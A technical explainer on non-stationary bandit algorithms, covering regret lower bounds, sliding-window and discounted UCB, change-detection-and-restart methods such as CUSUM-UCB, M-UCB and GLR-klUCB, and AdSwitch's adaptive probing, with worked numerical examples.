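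The algorithm's margins are conservative. Suppose there are two arms, 10,000 rounds and noise with standard deviation 1, and the leading arm's mean drops from 0.2 above the target to 0.2 below it. Ignoring chance fluctuations, the algorithm takes about 2,000 rounds to abandon that arm and loses about 400. CUSUM would take about 115 rounds and lose 23, but the two means would have to be known.

### Why one change still adds a logarithm

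A learner that knew the change times could restart at each one and keep its regret constant between changes. The factor of log T therefore comes entirely from not knowing when the changes happen. To prove that no learner can avoid this factor, Zhang and colleagues use two arms, one with a mean Δ above the target and the other Δ below it, that swap means at each change. Each change affects the rewards the learner sees, whichever arm it plays, because both means move by 2Δ.

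In their first proof, arm 1 is the better arm except during one short window, which could be any of $n$ windows of equal length. A learner with very low regret must play arm 2 for most of that window and rarely at other times, so its record of plays would reveal the window. Identifying the window takes about log $n$ of evidence, but noisy rewards from a window shorter than about log $n$/Δ² rounds don't provide that much. If the windows are a little shorter than this, the learner must often play the wrong arm for a substantial part of the window. Each wrong play loses Δ, so the total loss is of order log $n$/Δ.

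This doesn't work for a single permanent change. If the change could come after round 2,000 or after round 8,000, the two possibilities differ in 6,000 rounds and are easy to tell apart. Zhang and colleagues therefore measure how much information each reward gives about the change time, and show that the expected information from one round is at most 4Δ² times the probability that the arm played is bad. So the learner gains little information, on average, when it is nearly certain that it is playing the good arm.

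The complete record must contain enough information to locate the change to within one of about $n$ short windows with reasonable reliability. This again requires information of order log $n$, and by the bound for each round, it requires on the order of log $n$/Δ² bad plays. The resulting lower bound is a constant times

$$\frac{S+1}{\Delta}\log\frac{\Delta^2T}{S+1}$$

for any S ≥ 1, provided the horizon is long enough. It matches the algorithm's rate of growth in T.

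Constant regret is again possible if one arm stays strictly above the target throughout and no arm ever falls from at or above the target to below it. SIMPLE-SAT's regret then depends on neither T nor S. Outdated averages do no harm because an arm that once met the target still does, and neglecting an arm that has improved adds no regret when another good arm is available. The two-armed example with a target of 0.4 meets both conditions, so the improvement of arm 2 adds only a constant under this measure, although it forces a loss of order √T under dynamic regret. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that the conditions are necessary.

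### Rewards that only fall

Learners that must find the best arm can still avoid the √T loss if no arm ever improves, as is usually the case with news articles, which become less interesting as they get older. An inferior arm can then become the best only when the current best arm falls below it, and the learner sees that drop because it is playing that arm.

The algorithm that Seznec and colleagues propose for such "rotting" bandits, called RAW-UCB, contains no change detector and no forced exploration. It gives arm $i$ the index

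$$\min_h\left(\hat\mu_i^{\,h}+\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\alpha\log t}{h}}\right),$$

where $\hat\mu_i^{\,h}$ is the average of the arm's last $h$ rewards, σ is the noise level and α is a constant of at least 4, and it plays the arm with the highest index. If rewards never rise, an arm's average over any past period is at least as high as its current mean, apart from noise. Every window therefore gives a valid upper limit on the next reward, and the algorithm can safely use the lowest. After a fall, a short recent window gives the lowest limit and the old rewards stop mattering. If arms could improve, past averages would no longer provide an upper limit.

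Seznec and colleagues prove that, with high probability, whenever the algorithm plays an arm, the average true mean of its last $h$ plays is within twice the margin for $h$ of the best current mean. If an arm has a gap of Δ throughout a stretch without changes, the number of times $h$ that the algorithm has played it in that stretch must satisfy

$$\Delta\le2\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\alpha\log t}{h}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad h\le\frac{8\alpha\sigma^2\log t}{\Delta^2}.$$

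Each inferior arm adds regret of order log T/Δ per stretch. The algorithm requires σ as an input, but not the horizon or any information about the changes.

With α = 4, 0-or-1 rewards and a gap of 0.2, RAW-UCB's guaranteed limit on loss over 10,000 rounds is about 370 per stretch, or 740 with one change. A learner that probes for a hidden improvement and knows the reward probabilities in advance has a lower loss of 208. Over a million rounds, RAW-UCB's limit is the lower figure, at about 1,100 compared with 2,550 for the probing learner.

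The restriction to falling rewards helps when the gaps are large, but not in the worst case. Seznec and colleagues show that with a variation budget of B, falling rewards alone can force regret of order

$$(\sigma^2BKT^2)^{1/3},$$

which is the same rate as for arbitrary changes. The hard problems have gaps so small that the learner can barely tell the arms apart, even when it plays them.

An arm's reward can also fall because the learner plays it, as when a listener tires of a song. *Rotting bandits are not harder than stochastic ones (2018)* studies this case. RAW-UCB works whether rewards decline with use or with time, and it doesn't require specifying which. But if one arm's reward declines with use while another's declines with time, every learner can lose a constant fraction of the total reward.

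Suppose there are 10,000 rounds and no noise. Arm A gives 1 per play, but may drop to 0 after 5,000 plays. Arm B gives 0.5 until round 5,000 and 0 afterwards. If arm A never drops, the best plan is to play it throughout. If it does, the best plan is to play B for 5,000 rounds and save A for later. During the first half the learner can't tell which case is true. If it plays B $x$ times in that half, it loses $x/2$ in the first case and at least $2{,}500-x/2$ in the second. One of these losses is at least 1,250, or T/8, the lower bound that Seznec and colleagues prove for every learner. Even a single drop that is easy to see can therefore cause a large loss if the learner needed to prepare for it.

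### When hidden improvements are too small to matter

Arms may also be allowed to improve, as long as the learner always has an acceptable alternative. *Adaptive Smooth Non-Stationary Bandits (2024)* calls an environment safe if, roughly, some arm's accumulated shortfall never becomes large, however the learner narrows down the arms it is considering. A safe environment cannot have a "significant shift", a change serious enough that no arm remains acceptable.

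Suppose, as a rough threshold, that a shortfall over $n$ rounds counts as large when it exceeds √n, about the size of chance fluctuations. If arm 2 improves to 0.7 temporarily, arm 1 falls behind by 0.2 per round until arm 2 drops back. The shortfall reaches √n after 25 rounds, so arm 1 avoids a large shortfall if the improvement ends sooner, but not if it is permanent.

With a safe arm, regret rates can depend on the gaps and be far below √T. Up to a constant, the paper's rate is never worse than the sum of log T/Δ over the inferior arms in each stretch without changes, which is the rate of a learner that knows when to restart. It is also at most of order √(KT), regardless of the number of changes. These guarantees don't cover the permanent improvement of arm 2, because arm 1 is no longer safe afterward.

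### Control systems that reveal their own errors

In automatic control, normal operation can provide all the evidence the learner needs. Madhusudanarao and Singh (2026), in *Logarithmic Regret via Passive Change Detection in Piecewise-Stationary Self-Tuning Regulation*, study a controller that learns how a machine responds while keeping its output near a target. In the simplest case, the output's deviation from the target follows

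$$y_{t+1}=a\,y_t+b\,u_t+w_{t+1},$$

where $u_t$ is the input that the controller chooses and $w_{t+1}$ is a random disturbance with variance σ². The controller has to learn $a$ and $b$, which may change at unknown times.

The ideal input is $u_t=-(a/b)\,y_t$, which leaves only the disturbance in the next output, so the average squared output is σ². Suppose $b=1$ and $a$ rises from 0.3 to 0.8. If the controller keeps using the old rule, the output follows $y_{t+1}=0.5\,y_t+w_{t+1}$, and its average square rises to σ²/(1 − 0.25), or about 1.33σ². The controller can detect the change by monitoring the size of the output, without running experiments.

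Regret in this problem is the total predictable part of the squared output. Here it is σ²/3 per round, which is exactly the excess used to detect the change. This test could not detect a change in $a$ and $b$ that kept their ratio the same, but the old rule would still be optimal after such a change.

The algorithm, PIECE-CD, starts by applying random inputs to estimate the machine's behaviour. It then controls the machine and refines its estimates from the ordinary data. At regular intervals it records the squared output, and if the average of recent records exceeds σ² by half the smallest excess that it is designed to detect, it discards its estimates and experiments again. Madhusudanarao and Singh prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, its regret is at most of order

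$$(S+1)\log\frac{T+1}{\delta}.$$

For the theorem to hold, the controller must be given the number of past inputs and outputs that affect the next output, the range of possible coefficients, and the variance and maximum size of the disturbances. The disturbances must be independent. The machine must be stable without control, even as its coefficients switch, and the ideal input must stay within the permitted limits. Each change must raise the average squared output under the old rule by at least a known amount. The algorithm must also have enough time to learn and to detect changes before the first change, between changes and after the last one. An extended version covers some changes that make the machine unstable under the old rule, by also raising an alarm when the rule produces an input beyond the limits.

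The constants are very large. In the example above, even if the disturbances are always +1 or −1, the formula for how many records the detector averages gives about 1.7 million when T = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. The theorem therefore shows how regret grows over very long horizons, but gives no useful guarantee for a horizon of 10,000 rounds.

The result also relies on inputs not being penalized. Madhusudanarao and Singh say that a controller that doesn't know the system can't avoid regret of order √T in the related problem where inputs are also penalized. In their own problem, the ideal controller leaves only noise of a known size, so the detector has a fixed level to compare against.

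### Why the √T lower bound still holds

The lower bound proved by Garivier and Moulines, and later by Zhang, relies on a change that makes the incumbent worse than another arm by a fixed amount for a long time without showing up in the incumbent's rewards. The logarithmic results all exclude such a change. Poorer customers buy less at the current price, and a leading arm that gets worse gives lower rewards, so the learner can see both changes. An unseen improvement in another arm does no harm if the learner only needs to meet a target, and it cannot occur if rewards only fall. In the control problem, the learner can see the loss itself.

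In the proof with hidden blocks, the learner gets evidence of the change only by playing the improved arm. If the incumbent's rewards also change, every play of the incumbent adds evidence. The learner can then detect the change during a long block, so the argument gives only a small bound.

The visible change must also be large enough for the horizon. Suppose arm 1 slips slightly below 0.5 at the moment arm 2 rises to 0.7, and the learner knows the size of both changes. It can wait for arm 1's rewards to reveal the change, or probe arm 2 as before. A rough calculation, with a CUSUM threshold of log T for both methods, gives the smallest slip for which waiting is better:

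| Horizon | Smallest slip in arm 1's reward probability |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.07 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.024 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.008 |

Regret can grow logarithmically when the visible change has a fixed minimum size, because a visible change of any fixed size is large enough to be useful over a sufficiently long horizon. But for every horizon T, some visible changes are too small to help. A learner that must handle all of these, including a visible change of zero, still has worst-case regret of order at least √T.

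## How do bandit algorithms adapt when told how many changes to expect?

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2020) proved in *A Near-Optimal Change-Detection Based Algorithm for Piecewise-Stationary Combinatorial Semi-Bandits* that, with K arms and S changes over T rounds, no learner can keep its worst-case regret below order √(KST). A learner that is told S, but not the change times, can come within a logarithmic factor of this bound, at least when the changes are large and far apart. It can either steadily forget old rewards or run a change detector and restart after each alarm. In both cases, S determines how much reward the learner should give up to keep up with changes. EXP3.S, an algorithm for adversarial rewards, also takes S as an input.

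### Forgetting old rewards

Sliding-window UCB, which Garivier and Moulines introduced, is UCB with a memory of τ rounds. For rewards between 0 and 1, the index of arm $i$ in round $t$ is

$$\bar x_t(\tau,i)+\sqrt{\frac{\xi\,\log\min(t,\tau)}{N_t(\tau,i)}},$$

where $N_t(\tau,i)$ is the number of times the learner has played the arm in the last τ rounds, $\bar x_t(\tau,i)$ is the average reward from those plays, and ξ is a constant slightly above 1/2. In each round the learner drops the oldest round from the window, recalculates the indices and plays the arm with the highest.

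Discounted UCB, an earlier algorithm by Kocsis and Szepesvári, lets old rewards fade instead of cutting them off. Every reward loses a fixed fraction of its weight per round, so a play in round $s$ counts as $\gamma^{t-s}$ of a play in round $t$, for a discount factor γ below 1. With $I_s$ for the arm played in round $s$ and $X_s$ for its reward, the weighted count and average are

$$N_t(\gamma,i)=\sum_{s\le t:\,I_s=i}\gamma^{t-s},\qquad \bar x_t(\gamma,i)=\frac{1}{N_t(\gamma,i)}\sum_{s\le t:\,I_s=i}\gamma^{t-s}X_s,$$

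and the index is

$$\bar x_t(\gamma,i)+2\sqrt{\frac{\xi\log n_t(\gamma)}{N_t(\gamma,i)}},$$

where $n_t(\gamma)$ is the sum of the weighted counts of all arms. With γ = 0.9975, a reward loses half its weight in 277 rounds, and the weights of all rewards together never exceed 400.

Neither algorithm needs separate forced exploration. When an arm goes unplayed, its old plays drop out of memory, so its count falls and its bonus grows until the algorithm tries it again.

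### Choosing the length of the memory

Garivier and Moulines bound the number of times that sliding-window UCB plays an inferior arm. If nothing has changed recently, an arm with gap Δ needs about 4ξ log τ/Δ² plays in the window before its bonus falls to Δ/2. After that, the learner plays it only if one of the averages is unusually far from the truth. But the window forgets these plays, so the learner has to repeat them about T/τ times over the horizon. After a change, the window contains misleading rewards for up to τ rounds, and at worst the learner plays the wrong arm in all of them. The total number of wrong plays is therefore at most about

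$$C\,\frac{T\log\tau}{\tau}+\tau S,$$

where C grows like 1/Δ² as the gap shrinks. The first term is the price of noisy averages (variance) and the second the price of outdated ones (bias). The two balance when τ is of order √(T log T/S), and for fixed gaps the regret is then of order √(ST log T).

Garivier and Moulines suggest τ = 2√(T log T/S), which is 607 rounds for one change in 10,000. For the two-armed example, with ξ = 1/2 and no chance fluctuations, the approximate losses are as follows:

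| Window τ | Loss from retesting the worse arm | Loss after the change, at most | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 340 | 20 | 360 |
| 300 | 210 | 60 | 270 |
| 600 | 140 | 120 | 260 |
| 1,500 | 80 | 300 | 380 |
| 5,000 | 30 | 1,000 | 1,030 |

With a window of 100 rounds, the learner plays the worse arm about one round in six because its past observations of that arm keep dropping out of the window. With a window of 5,000 rounds, it rarely plays the worse arm before the change, but may then rely on outdated averages for the rest of the horizon. The total number of plays on the worse arm barely changes for windows between 300 and 600 rounds, so a rough estimate of S is enough.

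The losses after the change are upper limits. Suppose arm 2 has been the better arm and its mean reward falls from 0.7 to 0.3. With a 600-round window, the learner then makes about 160 wrong plays, rather than the maximum of 600, because arm 2's average falls enough for the learner to switch back to arm 1 long before all the pre-change rounds have left the window.

The window should be shorter when more changes are expected. With 25 changes in 10,000 rounds, the suggested window is 121 rounds. If changes occur at a constant rate of $r$ per round, the best window does not depend on the horizon $T$, and the regret bound grows linearly with $T$, as $T\sqrt{r\log(1/r)}$. If there are no changes, the best window is the whole horizon and the algorithm is ordinary UCB.

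For discounted UCB, the corresponding choice is γ = 1 − ¼√(S/T), or 0.9975 for one change in 10,000 rounds. The regret bound is of order √(ST) log T, slightly worse than for the sliding window, because old rewards never lose all their weight. But discounted UCB needs only two running totals per arm, while the sliding window must store the last τ actions and rewards.

### Detecting changes and restarting

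A forgetting learner keeps relearning the arms, whether or not anything has changed. With a 600-round window, it relearns them about 17 times in 10,000 rounds. A learner that restarts only after an alarm would ideally relearn them once per change.

Such an algorithm combines an ordinary bandit algorithm, the base learner, with a change detector for every arm. Forced exploration picks the arm in a share $p$ of the rounds, and the base learner picks it in the rest. The algorithm passes each reward to that arm's detector, and an alarm triggers a restart. The three best-known algorithms of this kind differ mainly in their detectors.

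Liu, Lee and Shroff (2017), in *A Change-Detection based Framework for Piecewise-stationary Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, proposed CUSUM-UCB. A bandit learner doesn't know the two distributions that Page's CUSUM requires, so Liu and colleagues average the first M rewards of an arm to get a baseline $\hat u$, and then keep two scores, one for rises and one for falls:

$$g^+\leftarrow\max(0,\;g^++x-\hat u-\varepsilon),\qquad g^-\leftarrow\max(0,\;g^-+\hat u-x-\varepsilon).$$

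The detector raises an alarm when either score reaches a threshold $h$. The margin ε makes both scores drift downward while nothing changes. If arm 2's baseline is exactly 0.3 and ε = 0.1, the first score falls by 0.1 per observation on average before the improvement and rises by 0.3 after it. Liu and colleagues tune their simulations around $h$ = log(T/S) = 9.21. At this threshold, their bound on the mean delay is (9.21 + 1)/0.3, or 34 observations of arm 2. A CUSUM given both distributions needs about 27. The bound on false alarms at this threshold is looser, at about seven per 10,000 observations.

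M-UCB, by Cao and colleagues, has a simpler detector. It takes the latest $w$ rewards of an arm, adds up each half, and raises an alarm if the two sums differ by more than

$$b=\sqrt{\tfrac{w}{2}\log(2KT^2)}.$$

It needs no baseline and works for any rewards between 0 and 1, but $w$ has to suit the smallest change that the learner wants to detect. For a jump of size δ, they recommend

$$w\approx\frac{4}{\delta^2}\Big(\sqrt{\log(2KT^2)}+\sqrt{\log(2T)}\Big)^2.$$

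For arm 2's jump of 0.4, this gives a window of about 1,440 observations and a threshold of about 119, so the alarm comes after about 300 new observations, more than ten times CUSUM's delay. The delay is longer partly because the detector lacks information about the distributions, and partly because its threshold is high enough to keep the probability of any false alarm in the whole horizon below 1/T.

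GLR-klUCB, by Besson and colleagues, requires no baseline period or minimum jump size. Its detector applies the two-sided GLR scan for 0-or-1 rewards to all of an arm's rewards since the last restart. The user sets only the tolerated probability of a false alarm. With that probability set to 1/√T and the threshold they recommend in practice, detecting the change in arm 2 takes about 48 new observations if the learner already has 200 old ones. To save computing time, they run the scan only every tenth round and try only every fifth split in their simulations, with a negligible effect on regret.

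The base learner of GLR-klUCB is klUCB, which replaces UCB's bonus with a KL divergence. An arm that has given an average reward of $\hat\mu$ over $n$ plays gets the index

$$\max\{q:\;n\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat\mu,q)\le f\},$$

where $f$ grows roughly like the logarithm of the time since the last restart. The index is the highest mean reward that the arm's data have not yet ruled out.

| | CUSUM-UCB | M-UCB | GLR-klUCB |
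|---|---|---|---|
| Base learner | UCB | UCB | klUCB |
| Detector compares | new rewards with the average of the first M | two halves of the last $w$ rewards | every split of the rewards since the restart |
| Forced exploration | a random arm with probability $p$ | each arm in turn, in a share $p$ of rounds | each arm in turn, in a share $p$ of rounds |
| Order of $p$, for fixed jump sizes | $K\sqrt{S\log(T/S)/T}$ | $\sqrt{SK\log T/T}$ | $\sqrt{SK\log T/T}$ |
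| Restarts | only the arm with the alarm | all arms | either |
| Smallest jump is an input | yes | yes | no |

In the two-armed example, GLR-klUCB's formula gives $p$ = 0.043, so the algorithm forces a play of each arm about every 46 rounds. Besson and colleagues also analyse a version that replaces S with the number of restarts so far.

If only arm 2 improves, restarting every arm throws away arm 1's record, which is still correct. But if both arms have changed and the algorithm has detected only one change, restarting only that arm leaves an outdated average for the other. Besson and colleagues found little difference between the two rules in simulations, though the result they prove for single-arm restarts is slightly weaker. Huang and colleagues restart every arm, arguing that partial restarts can be expected to help only a learner with prior information about the kind of change. However,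 in one of Zhou and colleagues' tests on news clicks, a learner that restarted single arms did better than one that restarted all arms exactly when the best choice changed.

With many arms, forced exploration takes many rounds, but the learner doesn't always have to play every arm. In *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments*, Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues (2026) identify smaller sets of actions that suffice when rewards are related. For example, if rewards are a linear function of $d$ features, playing $d$ well-chosen actions will reveal any change in that function. A website that shows five headlines at a time and records the clicks on each can check 100 headlines in 20 rounds.

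### What makes up the regret

Cao and colleagues' main theorem splits the regret of M-UCB into four parts:

$$R\;\le\;\underbrace{\sum_{j=1}^{S+1}C_j}_{\text{ordinary learning}}+\underbrace{pT}_{\text{forced exploration}}+\underbrace{\frac{2SKm}{p}}_{\text{detection delay}}+\underbrace{3(S+1)}_{\text{detector errors}}$$

Here $C_j$ is the regret bound of ordinary UCB on the $j$-th stretch without changes, of order log T/Δ for each inferior arm, and $m$ is roughly the number of new rewards the detector needs. The regret of GLR-klUCB splits the same way. Huang and colleagues show that the split holds for a wide range of base learners and detectors, provided the base learner ignores the rewards from forced exploration. The base learner then behaves between restarts exactly as it would in a problem without changes, so its usual guarantee applies.

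Detector errors add little regret because the threshold makes them rare. If the probability of a false alarm is at most 1/T, even a false alarm that ruined all T rounds would add at most 1 to the expected regret. With a probability of 1/√T, as in GLR-klUCB, this bound becomes √T, which is no larger in order than the regret from exploration and delay.

The algorithm uses S mainly to choose the exploration rate $p$. As with the probes of arm 2, the best rate makes the losses from exploration and delay equal. That rate is of order √(SKm/T), and the two losses add up to order √(SKmT). For jumps of a fixed size, $m$ is of order log T, so the total loss is of order √(SKT log T), within a factor of √(log T) of the lower bound.

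What if the learner is told the wrong number? If the stated S is wrong by a factor of $f$ in either direction, one of the two losses grows by √f and the other shrinks by √f, so their sum is multiplied by

$$\tfrac12\Big(\sqrt f+\frac1{\sqrt f}\Big).$$

An error by a factor of 4 raises the regret bound by 25%, and an error by a factor of 100 makes it about five times as large. Errors do less harm under full feedback, where Fixed Share adds only a logarithmic term to its regret per change when its assumed rate is too low. Zhou and colleagues calculate that if a learner isn't told S and sets $p$ as if there were a single change, its regret bound grows in proportion to S instead of √S.

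If all arms change at the same times, the algorithm can detect each change from the incumbent's rewards alone, so $p$ can be zero. According to Besson and colleagues, Mukherjee and Maillard used this to get logarithmic regret.

Liu and colleagues state a bound of order √(ST log(T/S)) for CUSUM-UCB with fixed gaps, but Besson and colleagues found mistakes in the proof. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, which requires a fixed number of observations, but here that number depends on the rewards. The algorithm may well satisfy the bound anyway.

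The bound for M-UCB is very loose at realistic horizons. For the two-armed example with a million rounds and the recommended settings, it comes to about 121,000. A learner that never left arm 1 would lose only 100,000 if arm 2 improved halfway through. The bound is this high partly because it counts each round of delay or forced exploration as a loss of 1, when the true loss is at most 0.2.

### How large and how far apart the changes must be

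The theorems about detect-and-restart algorithms all assume that the changes are detectable. Liu and colleagues assume that every arm that changes shifts by at least 3ε, that the algorithm is given ε, and that successive changes are more than KM rounds apart. Cao and colleagues require at least one arm to jump by a minimum amount at each change. They also require changes to be more than about $wK/p$ rounds apart, which is long enough for forced exploration to collect $w$ rewards from every arm. GLR-klUCB doesn't take the smallest jump as an input, but its guarantee requires the spacing between changes to grow like 1/δ² as the jump δ shrinks. The recent algorithm by Gerogiannis and colleagues has a similar condition.

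These conditions are hard to meet even in the two-armed example, where the only change is a large jump of 0.4 in arm 2. With the recommended settings, the M-UCB theorem requires change-free stretches of about 14,400 rounds, and the GLR-klUCB theorem requires about 42,000, but the whole horizon is 10,000 rounds. The M-UCB theorem covers a change of this size at the midpoint only if the horizon is at least about 260,000 rounds.

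The proofs need such long stretches because their argument for each detection relies on the earlier ones. If the algorithm has detected all earlier changes promptly, each detector has data from only the current stretch and will probably detect the next change promptly too. If the algorithm misses a change, data from before and after it are mixed, and the proof assumes the worst possible loss from then on. In simulations by Huang and colleagues, however, the algorithm tended to detect later changes even after missing one.

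Other experiments also suggest the conditions are much stricter than necessary. Cao and colleagues tested M-UCB on click rates from Yahoo's front page. For the window they used, the theorem requires jumps of at least 0.64. All the actual jumps were below 0.1, but M-UCB still had lower regret than its five competitors. Besson and colleagues ran GLR-klUCB on a problem with three arms, four changes and 20,000 rounds. The version given S restarted only 2.5 times on average, so it often missed changes. Its regret was 609, compared with 998 for klUCB without adaptation and 84 for klUCB given the change times.

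### Why a missed change may not matter much

A change that is too small to detect is often too small to do much damage. If no arm's mean moves by more than δ, the arm that was best before the change can fall behind by at most 2δ. As under full feedback, the most damaging changes are of intermediate size. Take the learner that probes arm 2 in 5.2% of rounds, the best rate for a jump from 0.3 to 0.7, and suppose that arm 2 improves by less than expected after round 5,000. With a CUSUM matched to the actual jump, its losses after the change are about as follows:

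| Arm 2's reward probability | Observations needed | Rounds needed | Loss after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 to 0.70 | 27 | 520 | 104 |
| 0.40 to 0.60 | 114 | 2,190 | 219 |
| 0.43 to 0.57 | 233 | 4,490 | 314 |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | 459 | more than remain | 250 |
| 0.48 to 0.52 | 2,877 | more than remain | 100 |

The learner never detects the last two changes in time, but it loses less from them than from the change from 0.43 to 0.57, which it detects just before the end. So it makes sense to tune a detector to the smallest change worth detecting, as Cao and colleagues recommend, and to accept that it will miss smaller ones.

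On long horizons, intermediate changes can cause this learner large losses. If it keeps $p$ proportional to 1/√T, the gap that takes the whole remaining horizon to detect shrinks only like $T^{-1/4}$, ignoring logarithms, so the loss from such a change is of order $T^{3/4}$, well above √T. The published bounds avoid this case by assuming a smallest jump δ, and the bound for GLR-klUCB contains a factor of 1/δ². Besson and colleagues suspect that this factor may come from their method of proof, which requires the algorithm to detect every change.

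A learner also loses little by missing one brief change. If arm 2 rises to 0.7 for 100 rounds and then falls back, a learner that misses the episode loses at most 20, and detecting it would have taken about 520 rounds. But fifty such episodes could add up to a loss of 1,000, and no detector that relies on so few probes would catch them.

Detecting a change can be worse than missing it. Suppose there are ten arms, arm 1 with a mean reward of 0.5 and nine others with 0.3, and one of the nine drops to 0.1. Arm 1 is still the best, so a learner that misses the drop loses nothing. An algorithm that detects it and restarts every arm has to relearn that the other nine are worse. By the usual formula for klUCB, it loses about 20 units of reward per arm doing so, or nearly 200 in total. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, a well-tuned GLR detector ignored small changes and so avoided many such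 needless restarts.

Harmless changes also raise S, and therefore the recommended amount of forced exploration. A learner told to expect 100 changes will explore ten times as often as one told to expect a single change, even if the best arm changes only once. *The Sample Complexity of Multiple Change Point Identification under Bandit Feedback* (2026) points to an algorithm by Suk and Kpotufe that responds only to significant changes in which arm is best.

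## Can an algorithm adapt to random rewards without knowing how many changes will come?

Yes, an algorithm can do this in the worst-case sense. *Adaptively Tracking the Best Bandit Arm* (Auer, Gajane and Ortner, 2019) gave the first algorithm that comes within logarithmic factors of the √(KST) lower bound without knowing S. Unlike the theorems for CUSUM-UCB, M-UCB and GLR-klUCB, its theorem sets no conditions on how large the changes are or how far apart they come. Earlier attempts had much higher regret. *Achieving Optimal Dynamic Regret for Non-stationary Bandits without Prior Information* (Auer, Chen and colleagues, 2019) lists one by Luo and colleagues with regret of order $S^{1/4}T^{3/4}$, which is about ten times √(ST) for one change in 10,000 rounds.

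### AdSwitch

*Regret Bounds for Switching Bandits* (Ortner, 2019) sketches the algorithm, AdSwitch, which works in episodes. At the start of an episode, every arm counts as good, and the learner plays the good arms in turn. When an arm's average falls clearly below that of another good arm, the learner labels it bad and records its average and the gap. After that, it only probes the bad arm occasionally. The learner keeps testing all arms for changes, and when it detects a change, it discards its data and starts a new episode.

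The probes come in different sizes. For each size $d$ = 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, down to roughly the arm's gap, the learner starts a probe in any given round with probability

$$d\,\sqrt{\frac{\ell}{KT\log T}},$$

where ℓ is the number of the current episode. The probe then lasts for about $2\log T/d^2$ plays of the arm. These are the values that Besson, in *Source code for Policies.AdSwitchNew*, uses in an open-source implementation. The average of $n$ rewards is uncertain by about √(2 log T/n), so a probe of this length can reveal a change slightly larger than $d$. The learner doesn't look for changes smaller than the gap, because a bad arm has to rise by at least its gap to become the best.

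Suppose there are a million rounds and arm 2's reward probability is 0.45, for a gap of 0.05. In the first episode, the learner's probes of arm 2 are then as follows:

| Size of change | Plays per probe | Average rounds between probes | Plays per million rounds | Loss while an improvement of this size waits for its probe, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 110 | 10,500 | 10,500 | 5,300 |
| 1/4 | 442 | 21,000 | 21,000 | 5,300 |
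| 1/8 | 1,768 | 42,000 | 42,000 | 5,300 |
| 1/16 | 7,073 | 84,100 | 84,100 | 5,300 |

A large improvement takes few observations to detect, but the learner loses a lot in every round until it notices the change, so it checks for large improvements often and briefly. A small improvement takes a long probe to detect, but the learner can check for it less often because the loss per round is smaller. The last column is the same in every row because the wait doubles whenever the loss per round halves.

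### Why the total stays near √(KST)

The loss from the probes hardly depends on the gap. For each size $d$, the expected number of probing plays per round is the starting probability times the length, or $(2/d)\sqrt{\ell\log T/(KT)}$. Each play loses the gap Δ. Because the sizes halve at each step and stop near Δ, the ratios Δ/d add up to at most 2. Over T rounds and K arms, the probes therefore lose at most about

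$$4\sqrt{\ell KT\log T}.$$

In the table, the probes lose about 7,900 in reward over a million rounds. If arm 2's probability is 0.3 instead, as in the original two-armed example, each play of arm 2 loses four times as much. But the learner then needs only the two shortest kinds of probe, so the total loss is lower, at about 6,300.

The delays add a similar amount. After an improvement of size $d$, the learner loses at most $d$ per round and waits an average of $\frac{1}{d}\sqrt{KT\log T/\ell}$ rounds for the right probe. Multiplying these cancels $d$, so the change that ends episode $\ell$ adds an average loss of at most $\sqrt{KT\log T/\ell}$. Over $S$ episodes, the total is at most $2\sqrt{SKT\log T}$.

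The episode number ℓ takes the place of the unknown S. The learner begins by probing as if one change were coming, and it probes more often each time it finds another. If it raises no false alarms, ℓ never exceeds S + 1, so the probes never lose much more than those of a learner that knew S from the start. Ortner states the resulting bound as

$$O\big(\sqrt{(S+1)KT\log T}\big).$$

Keeping a probe's plays close together matters. A learner that scatters single probes at a rate $p$ needs about $1/(pd^2)$ rounds to collect enough evidence of a change of size $d$, ignoring logarithmic factors. It loses up to $d$ in each round, for a total of up to about $1/(pd)$, which grows as the change gets smaller. This is why the detect-and-restart algorithms with a constant exploration rate could lose as much as $T^{3/4}$ to changes of intermediate size.

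The guarantee describes performance over long horizons. With the constants in Besson's code, AdSwitch labels arm 2 bad only after about 3,700 plays of each arm when T = 10,000 and the gap is 0.2. It would therefore alternate between the two arms for about 7,400 of the 10,000 rounds and lose about 740 in reward before its first probe.

### The same idea with contexts

A news site often knows something about each visitor, such as the device and the time of day. In a contextual bandit, the learner sees this information, called the context, before it acts. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each context, and dynamic regret compares the learner with the best policy of each round. *A New Algorithm for Non-stationary Contextual Bandits* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2019) proved that a learner can adapt in this setting too without knowing the number of changes.

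The learner can't simply treat every policy as an arm. With ten yes-or-no facts about each visitor and two headlines there are $2^{1024}$ policies, and a regret bound that grew with the square root of this number would be worthless. The bound that Chen, Lee and colleagues prove is of order

$$\sqrt{K(S+1)T\log|\Pi|},$$

up to further logarithms, where |Π| is the number of policies. Here log |Π| is about 710.

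The algorithm ADA-ILTCB+ divides time into blocks of doubling length. At the start of each block, it uses data from the previous block to choose a probability distribution over policies to follow. Later distributions explore less because the learner has more data. To detect changes, the learner occasionally enters a "replay phase", in which it temporarily reuses the distribution from an earlier block. Replays of about $2^k$ rounds start with probability proportional to $2^{-k/2}$, the same trade-off between length and frequency as in AdSwitch. At the end of a replay, the learner compares each policy's estimated regret with the estimate from the last full block, and it restarts if one is much more than four times the other.

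This needs only a moderate amount of computation if the learner has a subroutine that finds the best policy for any set of past data. But one of the constants is 12 million, and Auer, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their constants are much larger than those of AdSwitch.

### Diminishing exploration

AdSwitch is also expensive to run. Li, Hsieh and Huang (2024), in *Diminishing Exploration*, put its computing time at order $KT^4$, since it compares so many pairs of intervals, and propose a much simpler way to do without S. They keep the detect-and-restart design and change only the timing of the forced exploration. After each alarm the learner plays every arm once in a short session, and it spaces these sessions further and further apart until the next alarm. If one session starts $u$ rounds after the alarm, the next starts after

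$$u+\frac K\alpha\sqrt u+\frac{K^2}{4\alpha^2}=\Big(\sqrt u+\frac{K}{2\alpha}\Big)^2$$

rounds, for a constant α that sets the overall amount of exploration. With two arms and α = 1, the sessions start in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. A learner that has gone 100 times as long without an alarm explores a tenth as often.

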